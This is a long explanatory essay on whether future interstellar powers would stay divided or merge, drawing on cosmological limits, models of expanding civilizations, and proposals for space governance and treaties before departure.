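People often conflate the claim that separate powers can never unite with the claim that a single power can never split.

Control will stay divided if none of the powers can conquer the rest and at least one refuses to merge. If ten powers consider a union and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only about 35%.

A single power stays single only if no part of it ever breaks away for good. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord estimates that a signal from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies. If one power held them all and each galaxy had the same independent chance of ever breaking away, that chance would have to be below 1 in 29 billion for the power to have better than even odds of staying whole. Galaxies run by identical copies might not break away independently. But if they all changed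 their aims in the same way, they would still be one power, though its aims would differ from its founders'.

Easy defence supports the first claim because it protects each power from its rivals, but it weakens the second because it protects a rebel galaxy from its own government just as well. Loyal enforcers inside every settlement would help prevent rebellion only as long as their own aims did not drift.

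### How far can a late starter get?

The accelerating expansion of the universe limits where anyone can go. Ord measures distances on a map of the universe as it is today. At first, a beam of light crosses one light-year of this map each year. But the space between distant galaxies keeps stretching, and will eventually double in length every 12 billion years, so each light-year on the map takes the beam longer than the last. If a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t compared with today, the farthest the beam can ever get is

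R = ∫ c dt / a(t),

added up from today into the infinite future. This comes to 16.5 billion light-years, a region that contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. About three more galaxies slip out of reach every year. Sandberg puts this reachability horizon slightly closer, at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15.4 billion light-years.

Probes reach less far than light because the expansion of the universe slows them as they coast. By Sandberg's figures, a probe launched once at 0.5c can reach 1.24 billion parsecs, or 26% of the distance to his horizon of 4.71 billion parsecs. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, that range covers only 1.8% of the volume light could reach. With constant refuelling to keep its speed up, the probe could reach 2.36 billion parsecs, which covers nearly 13% of the volume.

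A power with much faster probes could therefore settle regions that a slower rival can never enter. Sandberg notes that one group can permanently outrun another this way, and that even a slow group could do it with a big enough head start. Settlements that far out need no defence against the group left behind, unless that group develops faster craft in time.

The overtaking rule still applies, but a craft that leaves h years late must now draw level before the early craft reaches its own limit, which is v₁ times 16.5 billion light-years if it keeps refuelling. If v₂ is the late craft's speed and the delay is much shorter than a billion years, this means that

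1 − v₁/v₂ > h / 16.5 billion.

After a delay of a million years, the late craft needs to be only about 0.006% faster. So the premise that later fronts cannot overtake earlier ones is false while technology is still improving quickly, but it becomes plausible once everyone can travel at the highest speed that physics and engineering allow.

Waiting also puts only a small share of galaxies out of reach. Ord estimates the loss at about 0.02% of the currently reachable galaxies after a million years and about 20% after a billion.

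Overtaking mostly changes how much territory each power gets. A slow power that loses the race to distant galaxies still has whatever it settled before the faster front went past. The number of powers would fall only if another power conquered, absorbed or outlasted it.

### How long do neighbours stay in touch?

Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies together as the Local Group despite the expansion of the universe, and other galaxies form groups and clusters of their own. Ord calculates that the Local Group will lose contact with its nearest neighbours in about 150 billion years, and that other groups will become isolated at about the same time. He cites earlier estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion years, and Sandberg assumes roughly 100 billion.

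Travel between groups ends before communication does. A power whose ships can sustain half the speed of light would have its last chance to reach a neighbouring group about 12 billion years before the last radio message could get there. For ships at 2% of light speed, Ord estimates that the last chance is about 80 billion years from now.

Olson, in his study of communication within an expanding civilization, treats the distance light can still cover as a budget. Reaching a colony at distance L and speed v (as a fraction of light speed) uses up L/v of the budget, and every one-way message after that uses up another L. The number of messages the colony can exchange with home is therefore

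n = R/L − 1/v.

For a galaxy 6 million light-years away, just outside the Local Group, n is about 2,770. It falls to about 1,510 for the nearest separate group, 11 million light-years away, and to about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away.

Settlers would reach most galaxies much later, when much of the budget would already be gone. The table shows how many one-way messages could still pass between two neighbouring galaxies that are 6 million light-years apart and in different groups. It combines Olson's method with Ord's estimates of how long settlement would take.

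| Share of reachable galaxies settled | Years from now | One-way messages left between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 billion | 570 |
| 90% | 60 billion | 95 |
| 99% | 100 billion | 9 |

Even nine messages would be enough to propose a merger, accept it and settle some of the details. Each message could carry a complete legal code, or a stored mind that could negotiate on arrival without waiting millions of years for instructions. Almost every settlement therefore stays in contact long enough for trade, persuasion or merger.

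Powers that share a galaxy can interact for much longer, because gravity keeps them within reach of each other. Ord expects the whole Local Group to have merged into one galaxy by about 450 billion years from now. Two powers that had divided the Milky Way between them could still fight, trade or unite for trillions of years after every other group had gone out of reach. So cosmic expansion can make a division permanent between groups of galaxies, but not within a single group.

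### Would lasting powers want to trade or merge?

Powers that raced from the same home star would probably end up with their holdings mixed together. This gives them a reason to trade, because after isolation any single project has to fit inside one group of galaxies. Suppose two powers split each of two neighbouring groups evenly. If they swap halves before contact ends, each can have a whole group to itself. Their shares stay equal, but the trade makes the division harder to undo, because they no longer share a border and soon neither can reach the other.

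The case for a full merger is less clear. Ord finds that distant galaxies might give only insignificant help with one enormous computation, because they would have to send back their results before isolation, while the universe was still fairly warm. A single group that waited until about 500 billion years from now might do about as much computing as a billion galaxies could do before isolation. This comparison depends on the argument for waiting, which Bennett, Hanson and Riedel dispute. If they are right, pooling resources early would be worth more.

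Trust is another obstacle. MacAskill suggests that two countries could make a lasting treaty by building it into the goals of all their military and law-enforcement AI systems, provided each could verify the other's systems. Powers a few light-years apart could exchange inspectors, but powers in different groups of galaxies would have to rely on inspectors who had left home millions of years earlier, and punishing a violation would take millions of years more.

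Powers could also come to agree without a treaty. If an argument persuaded every power to adopt the same goals, they would become a single power by Bostrom's definition. But MacAskill expects that people will be able to edit their own minds, and some might choose beliefs that no evidence can change. A power founded by such people could keep the same goals through 100 billion years of messages from its neighbours.

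A reader of Forethought's summary of his argument raised a different objection. If several undying powers had conflicting values, they might compete indefinitely, and natural selection would leave the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. Strong defences would weaken this selection by preventing powers from growing at their neighbours' expense, but a power could still outlast its neighbours. If one used up its energy in 50 billion years while another saved most of its own, the second could eventually take over whatever the first had left. It would have to do so before the two became isolated from each other, unless they were in the same galaxy group.

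### Can one power stay whole?

MacAskill thinks a government could turn short-term control into permanent control. If it is secure for 10 years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A government can last forever only if its risk of losing power keeps falling. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves with each new period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has only a 4% chance of surviving 30 periods, which together last about 10 billion years. MacAskill's example is a world government, which can watch its whole territory. An interstellar power would have to reduce the risk separately in every settlement too far away to supervise.

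By Olson's formula, the share of a civilization's final volume that can send at least one message home is 1/(1 + v)³, where v is the speed of the settlement front as a fraction of the speed of light. That share is about one-eighth at nearly light speed and about 30% at half the speed of light. It reaches one-half only at speeds as low as about 0.26c.

Olson considers a power that cares only about its home galaxy. Such a power might collect distant resources to make its home safer or to run more calculations, but colonies too far away to send anything back would be useless to it. He expects it to stop expanding before that point, which could leave up to seven-eighths of the reachable volume to rivals that valued settlement for its own sake.

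Once groups of galaxies are isolated from one another, no power can act beyond a single group. If a typical group had 55 galaxies, like the Local Group, 20 billion galaxies would form about 360 million separate regions. Nobody in one region could stop a takeover in another. If all the regions still had the founders' aims, they might count as one power under Bostrom's definition, but each would have to keep those aims without help from the others.

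A breakaway would also matter less by then. Ord points out that before isolation, a war or a dangerous ideology can spread between regions, so a civilization has good reason to keep its outposts in harmony. After isolation, a disaster can't spread to other regions, so each region could safely have more freedom. He also warns that values might drift so far that one or more new civilizations would in effect replace the original.

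The prediction of isolation assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and constant density means w = −1. Ord works through the alternatives:

- If w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates, and only a finite number of galaxies are reachable.
- If w is between −1/3 and 0, there is no horizon. Distant powers need never lose contact, and they could merge or fight at any time.
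- If w is below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, so no division of power is permanent.

When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1, but they had not ruled out the other possibilities.

### What would other civilizations change?

The discussion so far has treated an expanding civilization as limited only by its own factions and the horizon, but it might also run into civilizations that began elsewhere. Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models this with the mathematics of a phase transition, such as water boiling. In the model, civilizations appear at random places and grow like bubbles until they fill the universe.

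To find how much of space is still empty at time t, Olson considers a random point. It is empty only if no civilization has arisen near enough and early enough to reach it. If civilizations appear at a rate f(t′) per unit of volume and time, and one that began at time t′ has grown to volume V(t′,t), the expected number that could have reached the point is

N = ∫ f(t′) V(t′,t) dt′,

and the chance that it is still empty is e^(−N). When N is 2, for example, 86% of space is full. This basic formula treats all civilizations as equally fast and ignores the time they need to develop a region after arriving, which Olson adds later.

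Olson's default scenario has fronts moving at 0.5c. About one new civilization appears per billion years in every 100 cubes of space, each a billion light-years on a side. Olson chose these numbers for convenience, not as a forecast. In this scenario, the universe is already about 88% full. A civilization that started today would end up with 0.31 cubic billion light-years on average. A sphere of that volume has a radius of about 420 million light-years, which a front at 0.5c would cross in roughly 850 million years. With no neighbours, the same civilization could have filled a volume more than 7,000 times as large.

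In this scenario, a very early civilization can expect hundreds of times as much space as one that starts today. Speed matters more than how often civilizations appear, because the volume that a type of civilization fills depends on its rate of appearance multiplied by the cube of its speed. Civilizations that expand at 0.5c can fill as much space as civilizations that are 125,000 times as common but expand at 0.01c.

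Olson assumes that all these civilizations have reached the limits of technology, so none can take what another has settled. The premise that nobody can seize territory then also applies to powers with separate origins.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, tried to estimate the numbers that Olson had chosen for illustration. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. Their model has three parameters:

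- **How steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time.** If evolution has to get through n very unlikely steps, the chance that it has finished by time t grows as tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues use evidence from Earth's history to choose a middle value of n = 6, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.
- **How often grabby civilizations appear.** They treat the present date as a typical starting date for one, on the grounds that humanity might become grabby within about ten million years.
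- **How fast they expand.** We see no huge alien regions in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible for a long time before they arrived, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so an empty sky suggests that they are fast.

The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Many stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long, and if the chance of life rises steeply over time, most civilizations would appear far in the future. But if grabby civilizations soon fill the universe, any civilization that evolves in empty space must do so before then.

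Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives results from two of their scenarios. In the first, a quarter of civilizations meet a neighbour within 488 million years of starting out.

| n | Expansion speed | 1% have met a neighbour after | 25% after | 75% after |
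|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5c | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| 12 | 0.75c | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

These meetings would happen long before groups of galaxies lose contact, which takes 150 billion years. Human factions would therefore have alien neighbours while they could still trade, merge or fight with one another. Even a united human civilization would be one power among several. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that meet would fight or keep peaceful borders.

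Neighbours would also keep each civilization fairly small. If civilizations stop where they meet, Hanson and colleagues expect each to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density they use, a sphere containing that many would have a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. By Olson's formula, if the front moved at 0.5c, colonies at the edge could exchange about 70 messages with home at the smaller radius and about 9 at the larger. Alien neighbours would therefore keep a civilization from expanding into the outer region where colonies can never report back, which makes it a little easier for one power to stay united.

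The estimates depend heavily on the hard-steps idea, which holds that advanced life depends on a series of very unlikely steps. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged this idea in 2025. If they are right, humans may not be early, and the model loses much of its support.

The estimate of speed is also open to doubt. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* questions the assumption that expanding civilizations are easy to see. Hanson and colleagues accept that if these civilizations change their surroundings too subtly for us to have noticed, we cannot infer their speed from an empty sky. Ord adds that a patient civilization could hide on purpose by settling each galaxy but delaying any visible activity until the light could no longer warn a rival, though this would waste some starlight.

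A civilization might be hard to see even if it isn't trying to hide. In one of Olson's scenarios, probes travel at 0.94c and settlers take 800 million years to make visible changes after the probes pass. The universe is 98.8% full by today, yet observers in only 2.5% of the remaining space can see any sign of the expansion. An expanding human civilization could therefore find its way blocked with very little warning, and its factions would have to divide a much smaller territory than they had planned.

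## What could be decided before anyone leaves?

Everyone who might claim a star still lives on Earth or in low orbit, close enough to negotiate in person and see much of what the others build. Once settlers are light-years away, nobody can call them back to renegotiate. Before anyone leaves, people could forbid departure, delay it, or agree on who gets what.

### Forbidding departure

Hanson expects future governments to find a ban tempting. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he notes that human organizations have kept growing in size and scope and that few people want less government, so he thinks a strong world government is likely within a few centuries. People would rely on it to manage economic competition, overpopulation and value drift. Hanson expects these problems to be getting harder by then, because artificial life would dominate and natural selection would change it much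 faster than it changes biological life.

Independent colonies could undo this management. They might drop the limits on population or let their companies outcompete industries at home. Officials would also lose status if colonies didn't answer to them. The government could try to keep the colonies under control, but distant colonists cannot take part in government as equals without slowing every decision. A single group that escaped for good could fill the universe with its descendants, however many other colonies obeyed. Hanson therefore thinks the government might ban settlement beyond the distance it could manage.

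Hanson is predicting this, not recommending it. He imagines a long struggle between the authorities and rebels who try to slip past them. He notes that a civilization that stayed home would be at a great disadvantage if it met aliens who had expanded, but he doubts that a meeting perhaps a billion years away would outweigh more immediate worries. His only example of a successful ban is very speculative. He argues that if aliens are behind some UFO sightings, they probably come from a civilization that has for millions of years stopped its members from expanding.

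A ban has to work every year, because a single lasting escape defeats it. If the chance of such an escape is 1 in 1,000 each year, the ban will more likely than not fail within 700 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need to keep the yearly chance below about 1 in 1.4 million. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that people still escape from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce the number of escapes to zero forever.

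Enforcement would be easiest early on. Bringing one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probes to 0.8c takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, more than the world now uses in a year. Nobody could gather that much energy today without others noticing. A full Dyson swarm would collect that much in less than three millionths of a second, so inspectors could no longer detect a launch by looking for missing energy.

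Rebels could use far less energy by flying slowly, but faster ships might overtake them. A probe travelling at 0.01c needs 425 years to reach Proxima Centauri. A government whose ships could travel at 0.5c might discover the launch 400 years after it happened and still arrive first.

### Does every new settlement add to the danger?

A government might also ban departure to prevent a catastrophe. Stone (2025) makes this case in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, where he looks for disasters that could destroy a galaxy-wide civilization. His candidates include self-copying weapons, vacuum decay and strange matter, a hypothetical form that might convert ordinary matter on contact. If any star system could set off such a disaster, each independent settlement makes one more likely.

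Suppose each of n systems has the same independent chance p of triggering the disaster. The chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each system has a one in a million chance of destroying the galaxy, and there are a million systems, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. With 100,000 systems it is about 10%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. To keep the total below 1% in a galaxy of 100 billion systems, the chance for each would have to be below 1 in 10 trillion. The risk also builds up over time, so Stone concludes that a galaxy of independent systems would almost certainly destroy itself eventually. He thinks the most likely culprit would be someone who wanted to end suffering across the galaxy.

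The 63% figure depends on the systems being independent. If they all ran the same mind, faced the same circumstances and made the same choice, the chance of disaster would be one in a million however many there were. Real settlements would fall in between. Founders who worried about this kind of disaster would want settlements to be alike, but then one shared flaw could ruin them all.

The calculation also treats p as known. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the disaster is physically impossible and a 10% chance that it is possible, in which case each system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it. Each system's average chance is still one in a million, but the chance that at least one of a million systems causes the disaster is now only about 10%, because one almost certainly will if it is possible.

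So a lot depends on whether such hazards exist. Stone accepts that none of his candidates is certain to be both possible and able to destroy a galactic civilization, but he considers it extremely likely that at least one is. He also guesses that he has named fewer than half of the real ones. The evidence for vacuum decay is mixed. Cosmic rays have collided for billions of years at energies far above those of any particle accelerator, apparently without triggering it. This suggests that an accident is unlikely to trigger it, but gives less assurance that a civilization couldn't do so by deliberately concentrating the energy of a star.

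Stone assumes that destructive technology will eventually beat any defence. He compares this with nuclear weapons, which could destroy a country in under an hour even though it took centuries to build. The comparison fits vacuum decay, which nobody could stop. It fits self-copying weapons less well, because settlements watching for them across the galaxy might catch them while there were still only a few.

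If everyone stayed at home, the risk would build up more slowly, but it wouldn't disappear. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster in each thousand years, the chance that a single system causes it within a billion years is the same 63%. A ban also wouldn't stop aliens from causing a disaster. Stone therefore argues that if aliens exist, humanity has no long-term future whatever it does.

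The government needed to prevent all this might itself be frightening. It would have to watch every settlement, foresee hazards that nobody has discovered yet and remain stronger than anyone it governed. Stone says some of his requirements "basically describe God" and admits that the plan sounds authoritarian. A world government that enforced a ban on leaving would need much of the same power, and if it became a tyranny, its subjects could not escape. The ban would therefore risk tyranny to prevent a catastrophe that may be impossible.

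Stone wants people to leave eventually, but he recommends a long period of reflection first so that settlers can take a workable system of government with them. He also suggests that people could expand into virtual worlds and use other star systems only for materials, which would avoid creating independent powers as long as the machines gathering the materials remained under control. He thinks these plans might survive an early launch, because faster ships could catch up with the first settlers and invite them to join. But he has misgivings about this, partly because the settlers might already be able to defend themselves.

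### Putting it off

Some authors want the delay to be as long as possible. In a passage that Danaher quotes on Philosophical Disquisitions, Torres calls every second of delay "immensely desirable". Ćirković's reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, warns that people might take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

MacAskill's case for delay is more limited. He wants to keep options open, and argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that a rush for space could close them in two ways. A country or company that seized unclaimed resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance without fighting anyone. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system, so whoever allocates them will shape most of the future.

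MacAskill suggests restrictions that range from informal norms to bans on owning certain kinds or amounts of space resources. Some could require approval from many countries before anyone used a resource. Others could take effect only under agreed conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Under one of his sample rules, no single country or company could harness most of the Sun's output or claim most of the accessible stars and galaxies this century.

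MacAskill also likes rules that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill concedes that powers might spend heavily on gaining influence before each renewal.

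By Ord's estimates, waiting a century would put only about 300 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. *To reduce astronomical waste* therefore advises people to take their time before setting out and then travel very fast. One reader objected that settling the nearest galaxies first would provide far more resources for the research meant to happen during the wait. This is a good objection if the research needs enormous resources, but deciding how to govern a galaxy might depend more on time to think.

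The greater risk of a delay is that someone won't wait. In *3 stages of competition for the long-term future*, Stone argues that Earth's entire economy could not compete with a Dyson swarm. If everyone else keeps an agreement to leave the Sun's energy alone, a power that breaks it might end up in charge.

MacAskill hopes that repeated dealings would solve this. He suggests that agreements not to seize space resources, among others, could work as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 points a year to each side. A side that cheats gets 5 points in the first year, but then the other side stops cooperating and each gets 1 point a year. Over ten years, the cheat gets 14 points, compared with 30 if both sides had kept cooperating.

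This works only if the other side can still respond. If cheating in the first year gives one side a permanent lead, that side might collect 5 points every year, or 50 over the decade. So an agreement to wait needs inspectors who can find a secret swarm while other countries are still strong enough to stop it. Inspectors might have a year or two to find it if industry doubled every year, but an annual inspection would come much too late if industry doubled every month.

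A large swarm is hard to hide because its collectors give off heat. Restrictions on building in space are therefore easier to check than restrictions on software, which anyone could break inside an ordinary data centre. But inspectors would have to recognize a swarm while it still looked like an ordinary mine.

Timing is also a problem for negotiators. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission and a 25% chance of one by 2116, according to Stone. MacAskill thinks superintelligent machines could make widespread settlement possible much sooner. He complains that the relevant countries don't discuss the subject seriously, presumably because they see very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years as extremely unlikely.

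Countries' lack of interest in interstellar travel might make modest rules easier to pass. MacAskill reports Ord's suggestion that new space laws or treaties include a clause on travel beyond the solar system. The clause could require international agreement for such travel or for any claim to what lies there, or it could allow only trips that others can verify are for science. MacAskill thinks such a clause could pass without much opposition. However, countries that agree to a rule because they consider it irrelevant may change their minds when it starts to matter.

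80,000 Hours' *Space governance* gives another reason to start early. Rivalry over the first landing on Mars or the first permanent buildings on the Moon could create lasting uncooperative habits. If groups rush to settle space independently, getting everyone to agree to ban a dangerous weapon, or to pause and reflect before going further, could become much harder.

### Agreeing on a division

Rivals who won't wait for each other might still agree on how to divide what they find. Suppose two powers expect to win 80% and 20% of everything within reach if they race, and the race would use up a tenth of it. Racing would leave them with 72% and 18% of the original total. Both do better if they agree to an 80/20 split without racing. Any deal that gives the stronger power between 72% and 82%, and the weaker power the rest, is at least as good for both as a race.

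A less wasteful race leaves less room for a deal. If the race would burn a fraction w of the prize, and the two powers expect to win shares p₁ and p₂ of what remains, they will demand (1 − w)p₁ and (1 − w)p₂. These demands fit together only if

p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1/(1 − w).

The two expectations add up to 100% if the powers agree about their chances, and to more than 100% if they are too optimistic. The last column of the table shows how overoptimistic the powers can be and still reach a deal.

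| Share the race would burn | Acceptable share for the stronger power, if both agree on the odds | Excess optimism a deal can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.2% to 80.2% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 72% to 82% | 11 percentage points |
| 25% | 60% to 85% | 33 percentage points |
| 50% | 40% to 90% | 100 percentage points |

Suppose the race would burn a tenth of the resources, but the weaker power has secretly built a better engine and now expects to win 35% of what is left. It demands 31.5% of the total, while the stronger power still demands 72%, so their demands add up to 103.5%. The weaker power could prove its strength by showing its rival the engine, but the rival might copy it. Estimates of what a race would burn vary enormously, so it is hard to know how much disagreement would prevent a deal. If Sandberg is right that fuel losses would be tiny, two powers might fail to agree over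 a difference of one percentage point.

Fear of losing everything could make agreement easier. The stronger power's 80% might be its chance of winning all the territory rather than a share it can rely on. MacAskill makes this comparison about a race to build superintelligence, where he thinks 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. If each power considers four times as much territory only twice as good, the stronger one would accept a guaranteed share as low as 64% instead of the gamble, and the weaker one as low as 4%. Powers that want as much territory as possible would not have this reason to compromise.

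Some powers may have very little to bargain with. In Sandberg's model, a slightly richer group wins every target if each side can see what the other is doing. If that race used up a tenth of the prize, the richer group would still keep 90%, so it would have no reason to offer its rival more than 10%. Stone worries about a similar case, in which one superpower can reach other stars and everyone else on Earth can do very little about it. A negotiated division would then be nearly as unequal as the outcome of a race.

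This limits how fair a division could be. In his earlier essay for Forethought, MacAskill mentions that star systems might be allocated by finders-keepers, by auction or by some principle, though a misguided principle could lead to a bad result. A simple principle is equal shares, which would give each person alive today more than two galaxies. A power that expected to win 72% by racing would refuse if its people's equal share came to much less, but it might accept if nobody yet knew who would be strong. Two powers that each expected to win half would both gain by agreeing on equal shares, which is a good argument for negotiating before a clear leader emerges.

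Strength may also change after the negotiations. Suppose the stronger power expects its rival to catch up within ten years. It can race now and finish with 72%, or wait and probably have to settle for half. The rival would promise to accept only 20% later, but it will want to renegotiate once the two are equally strong. So the stronger power might race now, although both would prefer a promise that the rival could not break. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain some wars.

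A power could also sign and then launch in secret. Suppose the weaker one gets 20% of the prize under the agreement and could secretly take another 20%, but would lose everything if its rival caught it in time. It gains on average by cheating unless the chance of getting caught is at least 50%. If it could take the whole prize, that chance would have to be at least 80% to remove the gain. Catching it after its probes are out of reach doesn't count, because its rival can no longer punish it.

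After departure, the division has to hold without outside enforcement. Territory that each power has already settled may be fairly safe, if defence is as strong as Millidge argues. Territory that has been assigned to a power but that nobody has reached is the most vulnerable. A power that settles one star at a time would leave most of its share empty for thousands of years or more, and its rival could move in long before anyone objected.

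Direct launches could shorten this dangerous period. If both powers sent probes to all their targets on the same day, at the highest speed anyone could reach, neither could overtake the other's probes later. Each would only have to check that the other hadn't already launched at targets that weren't its own. If top speeds were still improving, though, a power could break the agreement years later and still get there first. (Commitments built into the probes themselves would help, if each side could inspect the other's.)

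Sandberg ends his study of space races with a warning about this loss of control. He found that speed takes few resources, but he thinks settlement could still lead to major waste if settlers have no ground rules, or bad ones, when they lose contact.

Sandberg's warning is in tension with MacAskill's preference for temporary rules. A law that lapses after 20 years makes sense on Earth, where people can meet to renew it. For a settlement ten light-years away, a single exchange of messages would take the full 20 years. Temporary rules therefore suit the period before departure, and settlers would need to take more durable rules with them. Mistakes in the durable rules would be very hard to correct, which is a reason to have few of them and to use the delay before departure to work them out.

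### What the law settles now

Existing law limits who may claim territory beyond Earth but does not divide it up. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The wording does not limit this to the solar system, so a country that landed a probe on a planet of another star could not lawfully annex that planet.

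The article does not mention extracted resources. On one reading, a mining company may own the ice it digs up without owning the crater, much as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the sea. On a stricter reading, taking the material appropriates the place by use. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023) notes that current multilateral agreements do not settle whether private operators can claim territory for their use or own what they extract. It adds that countries register satellites and other spacecraft in orbit, but that this process doesn't cover surface equipment such as mining machines.

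The distinction between a place and its contents works for small mines but would fail for very large projects. In the Mercury scheme, machines turn half the planet into solar collectors. If extraction is never appropriation, a company could in principle use up Mercury without claiming any of it. It is also unclear whether collecting most of the Sun's light would count as appropriation.

MacAskill describes the current American position on private extraction of space resources as very permissive. Under the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, an American person or company that mines the Moon, an asteroid or another celestial body owns what it digs up and may use it or sell it. In the same law, Congress said it was not claiming sovereignty over any of those bodies.

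The Artemis Accords apply a similar reading internationally. In 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed these non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. By July 2025, 56 countries had signed, but China and Russia had not. Signatories affirm that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation. They also agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations and to coordinate with each other to avoid harmful interference.

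These zones are supposed to be temporary, and they give nobody ownership. But a comment on *Space governance problem profile* argues that the Accords may allow something like the exclusive economic zones in which countries control the fish and minerals off their coasts. A mine that operated for a century could keep others away for that whole time, even if its owners never claimed the land.

The 1979 Moon Agreement was more restrictive and called for an international system to govern the use of resources. It applies only within the solar system, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Steer (2026) calls for new rules in *Today's space race could turn fatal* and describes the new race to the Moon as primarily geopolitical. The Federation of American Scientists warns that competition for resources could in the worst case lead to war, and that new treaties or amendments may take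 too long.

Countries could agree on how to interpret the Outer Space Treaty sooner than they could negotiate a new one. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a summary of MacAskill's ideas, proposes an international understanding of the treaty that would stop countries and companies from taking space resources in practice, even if they never formally claim them. This understanding could cover a Dyson swarm as well as a lunar mine.

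An agreement made before departure would still depend on countries that could withdraw from it. Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets any party withdraw on one year's notice, and in a year light covers less than a quarter of the distance to the nearest star.
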